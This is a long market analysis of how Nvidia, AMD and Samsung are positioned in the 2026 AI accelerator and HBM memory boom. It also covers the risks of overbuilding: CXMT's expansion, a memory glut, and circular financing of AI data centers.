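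Nvidia has also reserved more supply than AMD relative to its size. If Nvidia's revenue grows by 75% and its gross margin is 72.5%, the middle of its forecast range, its products will cost about $204 billion to make in fiscal 2028. Its $390 billion in commitments would cover almost two years of those costs. AMD's commitments would cover about seven months of its expected costs in 2027, although the figure for those commitments is older and AMD has since arranged more supply. Kress said Nvidia's largest commitments fall within the first three years, and Kerravala reports that some agreements run to the end of the decade.

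Even this isn't enough to meet demand. In August, Nvidia's customers planned purchases that would have doubled its revenue in fiscal 2028, but it had secured supply for growth of only about 70%, which it has since raised to 75%. If customers still want twice as much, Nvidia will fall about $106 billion short of demand, which is more than AMD expects from all its sales in 2027. AMD can therefore grow very fast without persuading anyone to prefer its chips, as long as it can get the parts, but that growth would be at risk once Nvidia could supply everyone.

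Nvidia's high gross margin also helps protect its lead by leaving it room to cut prices. Rising memory prices should reduce that margin from about 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter that ends in January, before Nvidia's own price increases lift it slightly. AMD's gross margin is about 55%. At a margin of 72.5%, Nvidia could cut its prices by 39% before its margin fell to AMD's level. Morgan's prediction that AMD would win a price war therefore looks doubtful, unless Nvidia refused to give up profit to defend its share.

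The reserved supply is an advantage only while customers keep buying. Nvidia is helping some of them buy, and Shilov puts its combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists credit support of up to $105 billion for a data-center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI companies. Kress expected companies that need Nvidia's financial support to provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028, or roughly $185 billion. Like the orders that AMD won with warrants, these sales are weaker evidence of what customers would choose without help. The other three-quarters should come from customers that have strong credit ratings or are backed by a company that does, and those sales alone would be many times AMD's forecast accelerator sales.

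### Huang's departure

On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, and that Kress would lead the company until the board found a permanent successor. The board cited Huang's personal conduct, not the company's performance. Huang offered to return, but the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

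CBS News reports in *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rival companies* that analysts expect his exit to hurt Nvidia and help its rivals, because he combined a long-term vision with close relationships across the industry. Those relationships matter for supply because Huang negotiated with suppliers in person. He joked in August that their share prices doubled the day after he had dinner with them.

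Nvidia showed no sign of damage in the first week after Huang left. The quarter it reported on 17 November had ended before his departure, so the sales figures don't show its effect, but Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 after he left. Kress said customers and suppliers were "100% behind us", and TSMC's leaders visited Nvidia that week. She was less definite about employees, who she said had "diverse opinions".

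AMD is unlikely to benefit much from the change before 2029. Nvidia has set its product plans through Feynman in 2028, and customers have already arranged buildings and power for its systems. Kerravala concludes that Nvidia can carry out its current plans without Huang but has yet to show who will decide what comes after them. The effects could appear sooner if key engineers left and Vera Rubin Ultra or Feynman were delayed as a result.

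## The view that Samsung gains whichever accelerator sells

Kim Dong-won, an analyst at KB Securities, thinks Huang's resignation could benefit Samsung. He told reporters that it might mark "a turning point toward a more diversified AI ecosystem", according to Nam. Samsung would gain from such a change because it sells memory to Nvidia's rivals, and it would still have Nvidia's orders if Nvidia kept its lead. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD and Samsung partnership on AI memory* calls this a "deliberate two-camp strategy".

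Samsung supplies both Nvidia and its challengers, but how much it gains depends on whose accelerators sell. It sells the two sides different products in different amounts, and it makes its money from memory, not from manufacturing other companies' processors.

### Samsung's largest customers

Nvidia was not among Samsung's five largest customers in the first half of 2026. TrendForce lists the five as Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple and two chip distributors, Hong Kong Techtronics and Supreme Electronics. Together they provided about 25% of Samsung's revenue.

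Nvidia could still buy a lot from Samsung without making the list. If five customers provide 25% of revenue, the smallest of them provides at most 5%, and Nvidia could be just below it. In the second quarter, 5% of Samsung's revenue was about 8.6 trillion won. SK hynix earned 17.6 trillion won from Nvidia in the first half, an average of 8.8 trillion a quarter. So Nvidia could have spent nearly as much at Samsung as at SK hynix and still been left off the list, though it probably spent a lot less.

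The list also covers everything Samsung sells, including phones and displays, and it ends in June. Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August, so the half-year figures probably exclude much of the HBM4 that Nvidia bought for it.

Even SK hynix now depends less on Nvidia. It got 13.35% of its revenue from Nvidia in the first half, down from 24% in 2025. Seoul Economic Daily, which TrendForce cites, attributes the fall to larger sales to technology companies that develop their own AI chips. Higher prices for ordinary memory probably also contributed by raising SK hynix's total revenue.

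HBM shipments are a better guide to the accelerator business. KB Securities expects Nvidia to take 35% of Samsung's HBM shipments in 2027, while the brokerage Macquarie estimates Nvidia takes about 65% of SK hynix's, Nam reports. The table uses these shares to estimate how each supplier's shipments would change in three cases, assuming both suppliers keep their current share of every customer's orders.

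| Change in HBM purchases | Samsung's shipments | SK hynix's shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia up 80%, others up 20% | +41% | +59% |
| Nvidia up 20%, others up 80% | +59% | +41% |
| Nvidia down 20%, others up 20% | +6% | –6% |

Samsung's shipments grow in all three cases, but they grow fastest when Nvidia's rivals do well. The results are rough because the two shares come from different brokerages and KB's figure is a forecast.

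KB's forecast also implies that Samsung will win back market share. The relationship is:

Samsung's share of the HBM market = Nvidia's share of HBM demand × Samsung's share of Nvidia's purchases ÷ Nvidia's share of Samsung's shipments

Analysts put Samsung's share of Nvidia's HBM4 in the mid-20% range, according to Tom's Hardware. If that share is 25% and Nvidia takes 35% of Samsung's shipments, Samsung's share of the HBM market depends on how much of total demand comes from Nvidia. Samsung would have 41% of the market if Nvidia accounted for 58% of demand (TrendForce's estimate for 2026), and 27% if Nvidia accounted for 37.3% (Morgan Stanley's projection for 2027). Both are above Counterpoint's March estimate of 22%, so either KB expects a strong recovery, or Samsung will get less of Nvidia's business than the other analysts think.

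Kim Dong-won names Google and AMD as Samsung's largest HBM customers. Google may matter more, since Morgan Stanley expects it to account for 36% of HBM demand in 2027, almost as much as Nvidia.

### How Samsung fell behind, and what HBM4 changed

Before Nvidia orders a new type of HBM in volume, it tests samples for speed, heat and reliability, a process called qualification. Samsung struggled to increase its shipments of the HBM3 series to Nvidia, and SK hynix became Nvidia's main supplier. Delays in HBM shipments contributed to a fall in Samsung's profits in mid-2025, according to Techzine's *Samsung and AMD strengthen collaboration on HBM4 for AI chips*.

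Samsung gave much of its HBM capacity to other chip developers instead. One was AMD, which confirmed in March that Samsung had become its primary supplier of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Samsung's broad customer base therefore results partly from its trouble with Nvidia, and is less of a deliberate strategy than Jon Peddie Research suggests. An industry official told Nam that Samsung's low reliance on Nvidia, once seen as a shortcoming, could now become an advantage.

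HBM4 gave Samsung another chance. TrendForce reported that Samsung and SK hynix were delivering paid final samples to Nvidia by December 2025. Briefly's *Samsung and AMD strengthen collaboration on HBM4 for AI chips* says Samsung then made its first commercial HBM4 shipments to Nvidia and AMD after passing tests at 11.7 gigabits a second per data line. In June, Huang confirmed that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had all qualified to supply HBM4 for Vera Rubin.

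Samsung's HBM4 is much faster than the industry standard, which requires 8 gigabits a second per data line. Nvidia needs the extra speed more than AMD does. The total bandwidth of AMD's MI455X works out at about 7.6 gigabits a second per line, slightly below the standard. Nvidia's Rubin works out at about 10.7, if it has eight stacks of the same capacity as AMD's. Any memory maker that meets the standard could therefore supply a stack fast enough for AMD. AMD probably values Samsung more for the volume it can deliver than for the speed of its memory.

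Samsung also makes its own base die, the logic die at the bottom of each stack. Its foundry produces the HBM4 version on a 4-nanometer process, while some competitors have to buy theirs from TSMC.

HBM4 has got Samsung into Nvidia's newest system, but SK hynix remains well ahead at Nvidia. Analysts estimate SK hynix's share of Nvidia's HBM4 at about two-thirds, which leaves roughly a tenth for Micron after Samsung's share. JPMorgan projects that SK hynix will supply only 54% of all the HBM Nvidia buys in 2026. If both estimates are right, SK hynix's share is larger in HBM4 than in the older types.

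Samsung and SK hynix are closer on HBM4E, the next version. Samsung began shipping samples around May and claims a bandwidth of about 3.6 terabytes a second per stack. SK hynix followed a few weeks later.

### The chips Samsung makes for Nvidia

Samsung's foundry also works for Nvidia. After the June meeting in Seoul, Jun Young-hyun, who runs Samsung's chip division, said the companies were collaborating on chips for autonomous driving and on Groq's AI accelerators (Jin, Lee and Yang, 2026). The companies also discussed HBM4E and its successor, HBM5. Huang announced in March that Samsung would make the Groq LP30, the chip in Nvidia's specialized inference racks, for shipment in the second half of the year.

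The LP30 lets Samsung earn money from an Nvidia accelerator that doesn't rely on HBM. But Huang expected few data centers to use Groq racks, so the order is probably small compared with TSMC's work for Nvidia.

Samsung could also benefit when customers combine their own processors with Nvidia's racks. SamMobile (2025) reported that Samsung joined Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme in October 2025 to help make custom CPUs and accelerators.

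None of these projects involves Nvidia's main GPUs. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) cites a June Nikkei Asia report that Samsung's foundry had either won orders from or was negotiating with Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Because the list doesn't separate orders from negotiations, it is weak evidence of how much work the foundry has secured.

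### The memorandum with AMD and the foundry talks

The March memorandum covers both HBM4 for the MI455X and DDR5, the ordinary server memory that AMD's Venice CPUs use, so Samsung can sell two kinds of memory for each Helios rack. The aim is to give AMD enough memory for as long as it sells these products, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Samsung ink memory supply memorandum for EPYC and Instinct products*. But the announcement gives no quantities or prices.

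Samsung also wanted foundry orders. Two days after the signing, *Samsung could get to make some of AMD's advanced chips* (Shaik, 2026) relayed a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Samsung was using HBM4 as leverage to get them. Shaik writes that AMD had until then relied on TSMC and another contract manufacturer, GlobalFoundries. Samsung was in a good position to bargain because its memory lines ran at full capacity throughout the first half of the year.

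Reports of a deal kept appearing, but without confirmation from either company:

- Korean media reported that AMD was evaluating a version of Samsung's 2-nanometer process, probably for the Venice CPU, according to TrendForce.
- After Su's March visit, the Korean outlet EDaily reported further talks about 2-nanometer orders. Wccftech's *AMD Eyes Samsung 2nm Tech As Alternative In Tackling Wafer Supply Constraints* described them as being in "advanced stages".
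- In August, Tom's Hardware mentioned reports of a 2-nanometer CPU order from a customer identified as AMD.

In October, Su returned to South Korea to secure more HBM, while Samsung still hoped to turn the memory relationship into foundry orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*. Farooqui (2026) wrote in *AMD continues to evaluate a chipmaking partnership with Samsung* that AMD was still evaluating Samsung as a chipmaker. Nearly seven months of talks had produced no announced order for an AMD processor.

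The most specific report came on 3 November, when Maeil Business Newspaper wrote that Samsung planned to make HBM base dies for AMD at its second fab in Taylor, according to Wang's *Samsung to reportedly make AMD, Nvidia HBM base dies* (2026). AMD would take most of the planned output and Nvidia some of the rest, but Samsung has not confirmed either order. Radar Digital's *Samsung prepares HBM chip factory for AMD and Nvidia in Texas* (2026) adds that the fab would use a 2-nanometer process and start production in 2030.

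Even if the report is right, the foundry talks would still be unresolved. A base die is part of the memory stack, which Samsung already sells to AMD. Making more base dies would bring work to Samsung's foundry, but AMD could still buy all its CPUs and accelerators from TSMC.

### The memorandum with Broadcom

The July memorandum with Broadcom is Samsung's best chance to profit from Google's TPU, which Broadcom helps develop. *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom* (Kim, 2026) reports that the memorandum runs through 2030 and covers memory for Broadcom's next accelerators, manufacturing on processes of 2 nanometers and below, and advanced packaging. The $200 billion in the title is still an expected amount, not a binding order.

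The expected $200 billion over five years averages $40 billion a year. Samsung's entire foundry business had revenue of about $3.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $13 billion a year. The first Taylor fab won't close that gap. Samsung reportedly charges about $20,000 for a 2-nanometer wafer, so Taylor's target of 50,000 wafers a month would bring in about $12 billion a year. Broadcom can't buy all of those wafers because Tesla is the fab's main customer, but even if it could, they would account for less than a third of the expected $40 billion.

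Unless Samsung's foundry grew to several times its current size, most of the $200 billion would therefore have to come from memory. The deal would then tie Samsung more closely to Google's accelerators but do little to help it catch up with TSMC.

Samsung's agreement with Tesla is much smaller but firmer. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 that runs through 2033, an average of about $2 billion a year.

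### Stakes in Nvidia's customers and competitors

Samsung has also bought shares in companies that could become foundry customers. It and SK hynix invested in Anthropic in a funding round that valued the AI developer at $965 billion, according to The Star's *Samsung, SK Hynix acquire stakes in Anthropic* (2026). Micron joined them as a strategic infrastructure partner. All three big HBM makers were involved, so the investment gave Samsung no obvious advantage over the other two in selling memory. Samsung's advantage is that it has a foundry, and the other two don't compete for foundry work.

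In July, Samsung's foundry reportedly won a contract to make AI chips for Anthropic (Zafar, 2026, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*). Anthropic also plans to install AMD's accelerators, so Samsung could supply both Anthropic's custom chips and the memory in its AMD systems.

Farooqui reported that Samsung took a stake in a would-be rival to Nvidia in September. This fits the same pattern, since Samsung can keep selling memory to Nvidia while it owns part of a competitor.

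### Why the foundry may gain little

Samsung's foundry is the weakest part of the case. TSMC has more than 70% of the foundry market, according to Open Magazine's *Samsung's AI Boom Delivers Record Chip Earnings. But There's a Catch* (2026). Samsung had around 7% at the end of 2025 and reportedly wants to reach 20%.

Samsung doesn't publish the foundry's profit or loss, but analysts estimated that the foundry and System LSI, the unit that designs Samsung's own processors, together lost 3.18 trillion won in 2024. The loss reportedly narrowed to less than 1 trillion won by the third quarter of 2025. The factories used about 80% of their capacity in early 2026, up from 50% in late 2024. Still, in July 2026 Samsung's executives said only that they were confident the foundry could return to profit. Its reported target is 2027.

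Samsung's main technical problem is its 2-nanometer yield of about 55%. It has responded by cutting its price to a reported $20,000 per wafer, about a third less than TSMC charges, which implies a TSMC price of about $30,000. If both companies fit the same number of chips on a wafer, a working chip costs the customer the same from either one when TSMC's yield is 82.5%. TSMC is cheaper if its yield is higher and Samsung is cheaper if it is lower, though the discount reduces Samsung's revenue per wafer.

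A discount doesn't help a customer who can't get enough chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung's own Exynos 2600 processor powers only about a quarter to a third of Galaxy S26 phones because low yields limit supply. Qualcomm, which supplies the processors for the other phones, might move work from Samsung's foundry back to TSMC for similar reasons.

Some customers may also hesitate to give their designs to a company that sells competing chips. TSMC doesn't design processors, so it doesn't have this problem. Samsung's chairman, Jay Y. Lee, has ruled out separating the foundry from the rest of the company.

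Samsung's foundry has won some AI work. Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, has ordered accelerators that combine Samsung's 2-nanometer process with its packaging, and Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry Taps Taiwan Partner Faraday* reports a 2-nanometer deal for a cloud AI chip. These orders show that outside customers will trust the process, but both companies are much smaller buyers than AMD or Nvidia.

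Samsung can afford to wait, because a foundry loss of 1 trillion won a quarter would be less than 1% of what its chip division earned in the third quarter of 2026. The foundry's problems limit how much Samsung can gain from the growth in accelerators, but they don't threaten its profits from memory.

### Nvidia's preference for other suppliers

Nvidia could weaken Samsung's position even in memory, because it wants more control over the base die. In custom HBM, the memory maker tailors this die to one customer's accelerator. Samsung reportedly agreed, at Nvidia's request, to use TSMC's 3-nanometer process for the base dies in Nvidia's custom HBM4E (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies*).

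Samsung would still sell the memory dies, but it would have to pay its main foundry competitor for a part it normally makes itself. Losing Nvidia's base-die orders would set back the foundry's recovery and weaken Samsung's argument that customers should buy memory, manufacturing and packaging from one company. The November report that Taylor will make base dies for Nvidia is compatible with this only if those dies are for other types of HBM.

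Samsung's competitors are looking at several foundries too. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* that Micron has confirmed TSMC will make its next base die, and that SK hynix is reportedly considering both Intel and TSMC. If all three memory makers used TSMC for Nvidia's base dies, Nvidia could probably switch between them more easily, and Samsung would have less to distinguish it from SK hynix.

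SK hynix also has the closer relationship with Nvidia. The two announced a partnership in July during the South Korean president's visit to Silicon Valley. TrendForce notes that Nvidia's share of SK hynix's revenue could recover in the second half of the year as SK hynix ships more HBM4 for Vera Rubin.

For now, this preference costs Samsung little. Nvidia can't get enough supply to meet its customers' demand, so it has good reason to buy from all three qualified suppliers. Samsung can also sell whatever Nvidia doesn't take to Google, Amazon or AMD. If HBM became plentiful, however, Nvidia could cut its orders from Samsung and Micron first, and Samsung's other customers could bargain for lower prices.

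High memory prices also reduced the profitability of Samsung's phone division in the second quarter, despite higher sales, and the company expected the problem to last through the second half, Open Magazine reports. In the third quarter, Samsung's businesses other than chips earned only about 0.9 trillion won of its 107.4 trillion won operating profit. Selling to every accelerator maker protects Samsung if one loses customers to another, but not if they all buy less memory at once.

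## The view that the industry is spending too much

Some investors think AI companies and their suppliers are building more than users will pay for. If the largest data-center owners cut their orders at the same time, Samsung, AMD and Nvidia would all have too much capacity or too many parts, no matter whose accelerator is best. This worry helped push chip shares down several times in the summer of 2026, even as the companies reported record results.

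### Share prices after good results

On 7 July, Samsung estimated that its second-quarter operating profit had risen 19-fold, to more than it had earned in the previous three years combined. Its market value still dropped by over $80 billion, according to FBC News' *Samsung posts record Q2 profit on AI chip demand despite share fall* (2026). The shares fell 6.9%. Axios' *Chip stocks plunge despite strong report from Samsung* (2026) cites Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, on fears that spending on AI infrastructure couldn't keep growing fast enough to sustain the rise in memory prices.

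The fall spread to companies that sell chipmaking machines. ASML's shares fell 5.5% in Amsterdam, and those of Applied Materials and Lam Research each fell about 4.9% before the US market opened, according to Morningstar's *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback*. Investors therefore seem to have feared both that memory would get cheaper and that chipmakers would build fewer factories.

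Samsung's full results on 30 July had a much smaller effect, with Kyal describing the shares as flat to slightly lower afterwards. Most of that week's fall came earlier. Chip shares dropped on 28 July, which Forkast links to fears about circular funding among AI start-ups and about Chinese makers of chip equipment. SK hynix lost more than 9% the next day, after its profit fell short of forecasts. Kim (2026), in *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit — and investors sell off anyway*, adds concerns about the Korean companies' huge plans for new factories and the strong stock-market debut of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. He also notes that small investors often cause sharp swings in South Korean shares, so little can be concluded from a single day's move.

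Samsung spent much less than forecast in that quarter, and its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) was 66% higher than forecast, so its spending can't have been the problem. Its shares later rose after Amazon and Microsoft reported strong earnings. Investors were evidently paying more attention to Samsung's customers than to its record profit.

AMD's shares moved more sharply, rising by over 7% on 4 August before the company published its results and then falling 9% in after-hours trading, according to Benzinga's *AMD Earnings 'Were Good,' Says Analyst Even as Stock Sinks 9%* (2026). Singh and Agarwal (2026) reported in *AMD falls as investors demand bigger AI payoff* that the shares were down 6.6% at $482.53 during the next day's session, a loss of close to $59 billion in market value. That left the shares roughly where they had been before the 7% rise.

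Analysts offered several explanations for the fall in AMD's shares. In *AMD postQ*, Sharma (2026) blames the unexpectedly high capex. But the loss in market value was more than 100 times the extra spending, so capex can explain it only if investors expected much more to follow. According to Pedone, in *3 reasons AMD's stock is falling*, J.P. Morgan's Harlan Sur pointed to a gross margin forecast slightly lower than investors had hoped. Others thought expectations were too high, since the shares had more than doubled in 2026. Elon Musk had also decided that SpaceX would use only Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's shares rose 3.3% in early trading while AMD's fell. This suggests investors were worried about AMD itself at least as much as about AI spending in general.

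After AMD's results, analysts cut their forecasts of its free cash flow by 47.2% for the third quarter and 13.8% for the year, and raised their capex forecasts by 120% and 84.2% for the same periods. They also raised their revenue forecasts, Sharma reports.

In November, by contrast, AMD's shares rose about 8% in after-hours trading when it reported its third-quarter results, according to 박. Its revenue forecast for the next quarter was 4.7% above analysts' estimates, compared with 3.8% in August. Such a small difference can hardly explain the opposite reaction, but lower expectations might, because the shares had slipped since August.

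### How a memory shortage becomes a glut

Memory chips of the same type are largely interchangeable, so a shortage can raise their price quickly. High prices give every maker a reason to build a new fab, but building one takes years. Suppose the market is short of 30 units of memory a month and four companies each decide to add 20. If they all finish at about the same time, they add 80 units a month, and prices fall unless demand has grown by at least 50.

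Prices can then stay low for a long time. Most of the cost of a fab is the building and machines, which the owner has already paid for. It makes sense to keep running the fab as long as the chips sell for more than the materials, power and labor used to make them, even if the company as a whole is losing money.

Samsung went through such a downturn in 2023, when demand for phones and computers weakened and customers used up memory they had already bought. Samsung's total operating profit fell from 43.4 trillion won in 2022 to 6.6 trillion in 2023, when the chip division lost about 14.9 trillion. Total profit recovered to 32.7 trillion won in 2024 and 43.6 trillion in 2025, before the records of 2026. The chip division's profit in the second quarter of 2026 was over 220 times its level a year earlier, according to *Samsung profit jumps 1,814% as South Korean tech giants benefit* (Katanich,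 2026). The comparison starts from a very weak quarter, but it shows how strongly profits depend on memory prices.

Samsung's profit is just as sensitive to falling prices. Its chip division had revenue of 127.5 trillion won in the second quarter. If chip prices had been half as high, with the same costs and sales volumes, the division's profit would have been about 64 trillion won lower. Samsung as a whole would still have made about 26 trillion won, more than the 21 trillion a quarter that its 2026 facilities plan requires. But that wouldn't cover the average of 35 trillion won a quarter that its long-term plan requires for chips in South Korea. After a price collapse of this size, Samsung could therefore finish its current projects but would probably have to delay later ones.

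Samsung's profits already appear to be growing more slowly than analysts expected. In August, analysts' forecasts implied a third-quarter operating profit of about 118 trillion won, but Samsung made 107.4 trillion, 9% less. Higher pay may account for some of the shortfall. Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* estimates Samsung's operating margin on memory at 71%, compared with 80% at Micron, and attributes the gap to a new agreement with Samsung's union. Morningstar expects the cycle to turn down in 2029, after large additions to capacity in 2027 and 2028.

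If that is right, Samsung's P5 fab, scheduled to start in 2028, would benefit from high prices for only about a year. The second fab at Taylor would open after the downturn had begun. That fab won't depend directly on memory prices, but Samsung is paying for it with profits from memory.

### CXMT's new factories

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the main new competitor in DRAM, shows how high prices attract extra supply. Its gross margin reached 87% in the second quarter, and it earned 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of the year, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). That is more than the 57.9 billion yuan ($8.55 billion) it raised by listing its shares in Shanghai in July. A leading-edge DRAM fab typically costs over $10 billion, so the half-year profit, about $11.5 billion at the same exchange rate, might pay for one.

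Estimates of CXMT's capacity differ somewhat, partly because they include different projects.

| Date | Wafers a month | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 300,000 to 320,000 | Reuters; Counterpoint |
| End of 2026 | 350,000 | TechPowerUp; Dealsite |
| 2027 | 420,000 | Counterpoint |
| End of 2028 | 500,000 | Dealsite |
| If it completes all the fabs under construction or discussion | Over 600,000 | Reuters |

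TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026) compares the figure for the end of 2026 with a projected 375,000 wafers at Micron. But CXMT had only 10% of the DRAM market in the second quarter, while Micron had 24%, according to CCPIT's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026). CXMT earns less than Micron from each wafer because its older processes store less data on it and because Micron also sells expensive HBM. Counting wafers therefore exaggerates how close CXMT is to its rivals. Even so, the combined share of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron fell from 94% to 87% in a year.

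CXMT hasn't started a price war. PC makers including HP, Asus and Acer have begun using small amounts of its memory, and TrendForce cites a report that they pay about as much for it as for Samsung's. Another report puts its prices 5–10% below those of Samsung and SK hynix. But EconoTimes' *China's Planned Fab Expansion May Weigh on DRAM Contract Prices* (2026) reports that CXMT plans ten new fabs, with most of the capacity expected within two years, and that a former president of the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya thinks they could push contract prices down.

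CXMT may keep building even when prices fall. Counterpoint Research (2026) considers a 15% market share the minimum for long-term survival. In 2008, Taiwan's DRAM makers fell below that share, couldn't pay for their next fabs and shrank to about 3%. CXMT is still below 15%, so it has a strong reason to expand. It is seeking money from a local government body for another fab in Beijing.

CXMT's threat to HBM is less immediate. The company is still developing HBM3, while Samsung is already selling HBM4, and US export controls keep CXMT from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Counterpoint thinks CXMT could reach $2 billion of HBM revenue by 2028, mainly from Huawei's accelerators. But if CXMT made ordinary DRAM unprofitable, Samsung and SK hynix would have more reason to keep moving production to HBM. The extra supply would lower HBM prices, which would help AMD and Nvidia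 but reduce the profits that pay for Samsung's factories.

### A few buyers and a lot of borrowing

Demand for accelerators comes largely from a small group of companies. Hyperscalers alone provided 56% of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-center revenue, and AMD's largest deals are with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Even if these customers spent as much in 2027 as in 2026, suppliers that had prepared for growth of 75% or more would have far too much supply.

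The customers now borrow more of the money they spend. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. The bank expects hyperscalers to more than double their AI-related bond sales in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. The bank expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027.

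Bonds are only part of what hyperscalers owe. In a common arrangement, a separate company borrows the money for a data center, and a hyperscaler promises to rent the building or guarantees the debt. The loan appears in the separate company's accounts, but the hyperscaler has to pay even if it no longer needs the building. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion and says they could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

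A rough calculation shows what this revenue would have to cover. Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $60 billion, including $40 billion for Nvidia's systems. Suppose the owner borrows the whole sum at 6%, uses the systems for five years and everything else for twenty, and pays 7 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity.

| $ billion a year | Systems last five years | Systems last three years |
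|---|---|---|
| Wear and replacement of systems | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| Wear and replacement of everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Interest in the first year | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Electricity at full power | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 13.2 | 18.5 |

The owner therefore needs at least $13 billion a year from each gigawatt, before paying staff, and 40% more if the systems are obsolete after three years. The lifetime of the accelerators affects this figure far more than the price of electricity does. Nvidia and AMD both plan to release a better system every year, so older ones may lose value quickly unless computing capacity remains scarce.

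The Bank of England credits AI investment with supporting global growth and isn't predicting a crash. It found that the UK financial system had coped well with recent large market swings. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November before recovering part of it.

### How a supplier's money can return as sales

The Bank of England is worried about "circular" financing, which includes deals in which suppliers fund their own customers. AMD has committed $5 billion to Anthropic, which plans to install AMD's accelerators. If Anthropic spent the whole sum on Helios racks and AMD earned its usual gross margin of 55% on them, AMD would make a gross profit of $2.75 billion.

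1. AMD pays Anthropic $5 billion and receives shares. It records them as an asset, so its profit doesn't change.
2. Anthropic pays AMD $5 billion for racks.
3. AMD reports $5 billion of revenue and, after $2.25 billion of costs, $2.75 billion of gross profit.

AMD's sales have grown by $5 billion, but no money has come in from outside the two companies. AMD has in effect exchanged racks that cost $2.25 billion for shares it values at $5 billion. This could turn out very well if Anthropic prospers. If the shares became worthless, AMD would write off $5 billion, wiping out the $2.75 billion profit and leaving it $2.25 billion worse off. It would probably also lose a customer.

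The risk from this deal looks small. AMD's $5 billion is about half a percent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in the funding round that Samsung joined, so Anthropic doesn't depend on it. Nvidia is much more exposed, because about a quarter of its expected business in fiscal 2028 depends on such support.

A share grant can have the same result less directly. OpenAI and Meta earn AMD shares through warrants as they buy its accelerators, and they could sell those shares to other investors and spend the money on more racks. AMD's existing shareholders would then have paid for part of its sales. The accounting for these warrants was one of the main topics of AMD's November earnings call, according to 东方财富网.

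Warrants can also magnify both booms and slumps. A large order tends to raise AMD's share price, which makes the warrants more valuable and further orders cheaper for the customer. When the share price falls, the discount shrinks, and it disappears for any shares whose price target AMD doesn't reach. Customers would therefore get a smaller discount in a downturn, when they might need it most.

### Contracts and rising use

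Chipmakers reply that customers have already committed to buying much of the new supply. Samsung announced in April that it had signed binding multiyear contracts, without disclosing the customers or terms, according to Daily Sabah's *Samsung chip income soars nearly 50-fold for record quarterly profit*. In July, Kim Jaejune of Samsung's memory division said the company had long-term contracts with five major data-center companies and was negotiating with others.

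How much such contracts protect Samsung depends on whether they fix the price. If a customer has to buy a certain amount at the market price, Samsung can keep its factories busy, but its profit still falls if the price does. A contract that fixes both the amount and the price protects Samsung better, but gives the customer a strong reason to renegotiate if memory elsewhere becomes much cheaper. The contracts are good evidence that customers were worried about supply in 2026, but because the terms are secret, they are weaker evidence that Samsung's profits will last.

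Prepayments are more reliable than promises to buy, because a customer that cancels loses money. They also move the risk to the buyer. If AMD pays in advance for memory and its own customers then delay their data centers, AMD has less cash and more memory than it needs, while the memory maker keeps the money. AMD's advances to suppliers are small next to its purchase commitments, so it has not prepaid for most of the demand it has guaranteed them.

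Defenders of the spending also argue that people and companies are using much more AI. Su said in November that cloud companies had added a lot of AMD's EPYC processors to run personal and business agents, Kovar reports. Growing use makes it less likely that new data centers will stand empty, which is the worst outcome for companies that borrowed to build them.

Rising use doesn't guarantee enough revenue, though. If people use ten times as many tokens and the price per token falls by 90%, AI companies earn no more than before. Competition among accelerator makers adds to the pressure on prices, because AMD and Nvidia both promise cheaper tokens as their main benefit. Jacob Bourne of the research firm Emarketer told SiliconANGLE that investors were moving from "rewarding AI spending to demanding AI returns".

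### AMD's forecast of a $1.4 trillion market

At its July event, AMD predicted that the market for AI accelerators and systems would reach $1.4 trillion a year. AMD has an interest in this forecast, which helps it justify its spending to shareholders and persuade suppliers to expand.

Reports disagree on the date. Sharma, whose account includes material from AMD's presentation, gives 2030, while SiliconANGLE gives 2028. The later date is more likely to be right. AMD's 2025 forecast was for $500 billion in 2028, so SiliconANGLE may have attached the old date to the new figure. The reports also disagree on whether the wider $2 trillion market is the whole semiconductor industry, as SiliconANGLE says, or computing chips alone, as Sharma says.

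The growth the forecast requires depends heavily on its date. If Nvidia and AMD meet their own forecasts, they will sell about $727 billion of accelerators and related data-center products in 2027. From that base, which excludes other suppliers, the market would have to grow by 24% a year to reach $1.4 trillion in 2030, or by 93% in one year to reach it in 2028. The 24% rate is fairly modest compared with the 75% growth that Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028.

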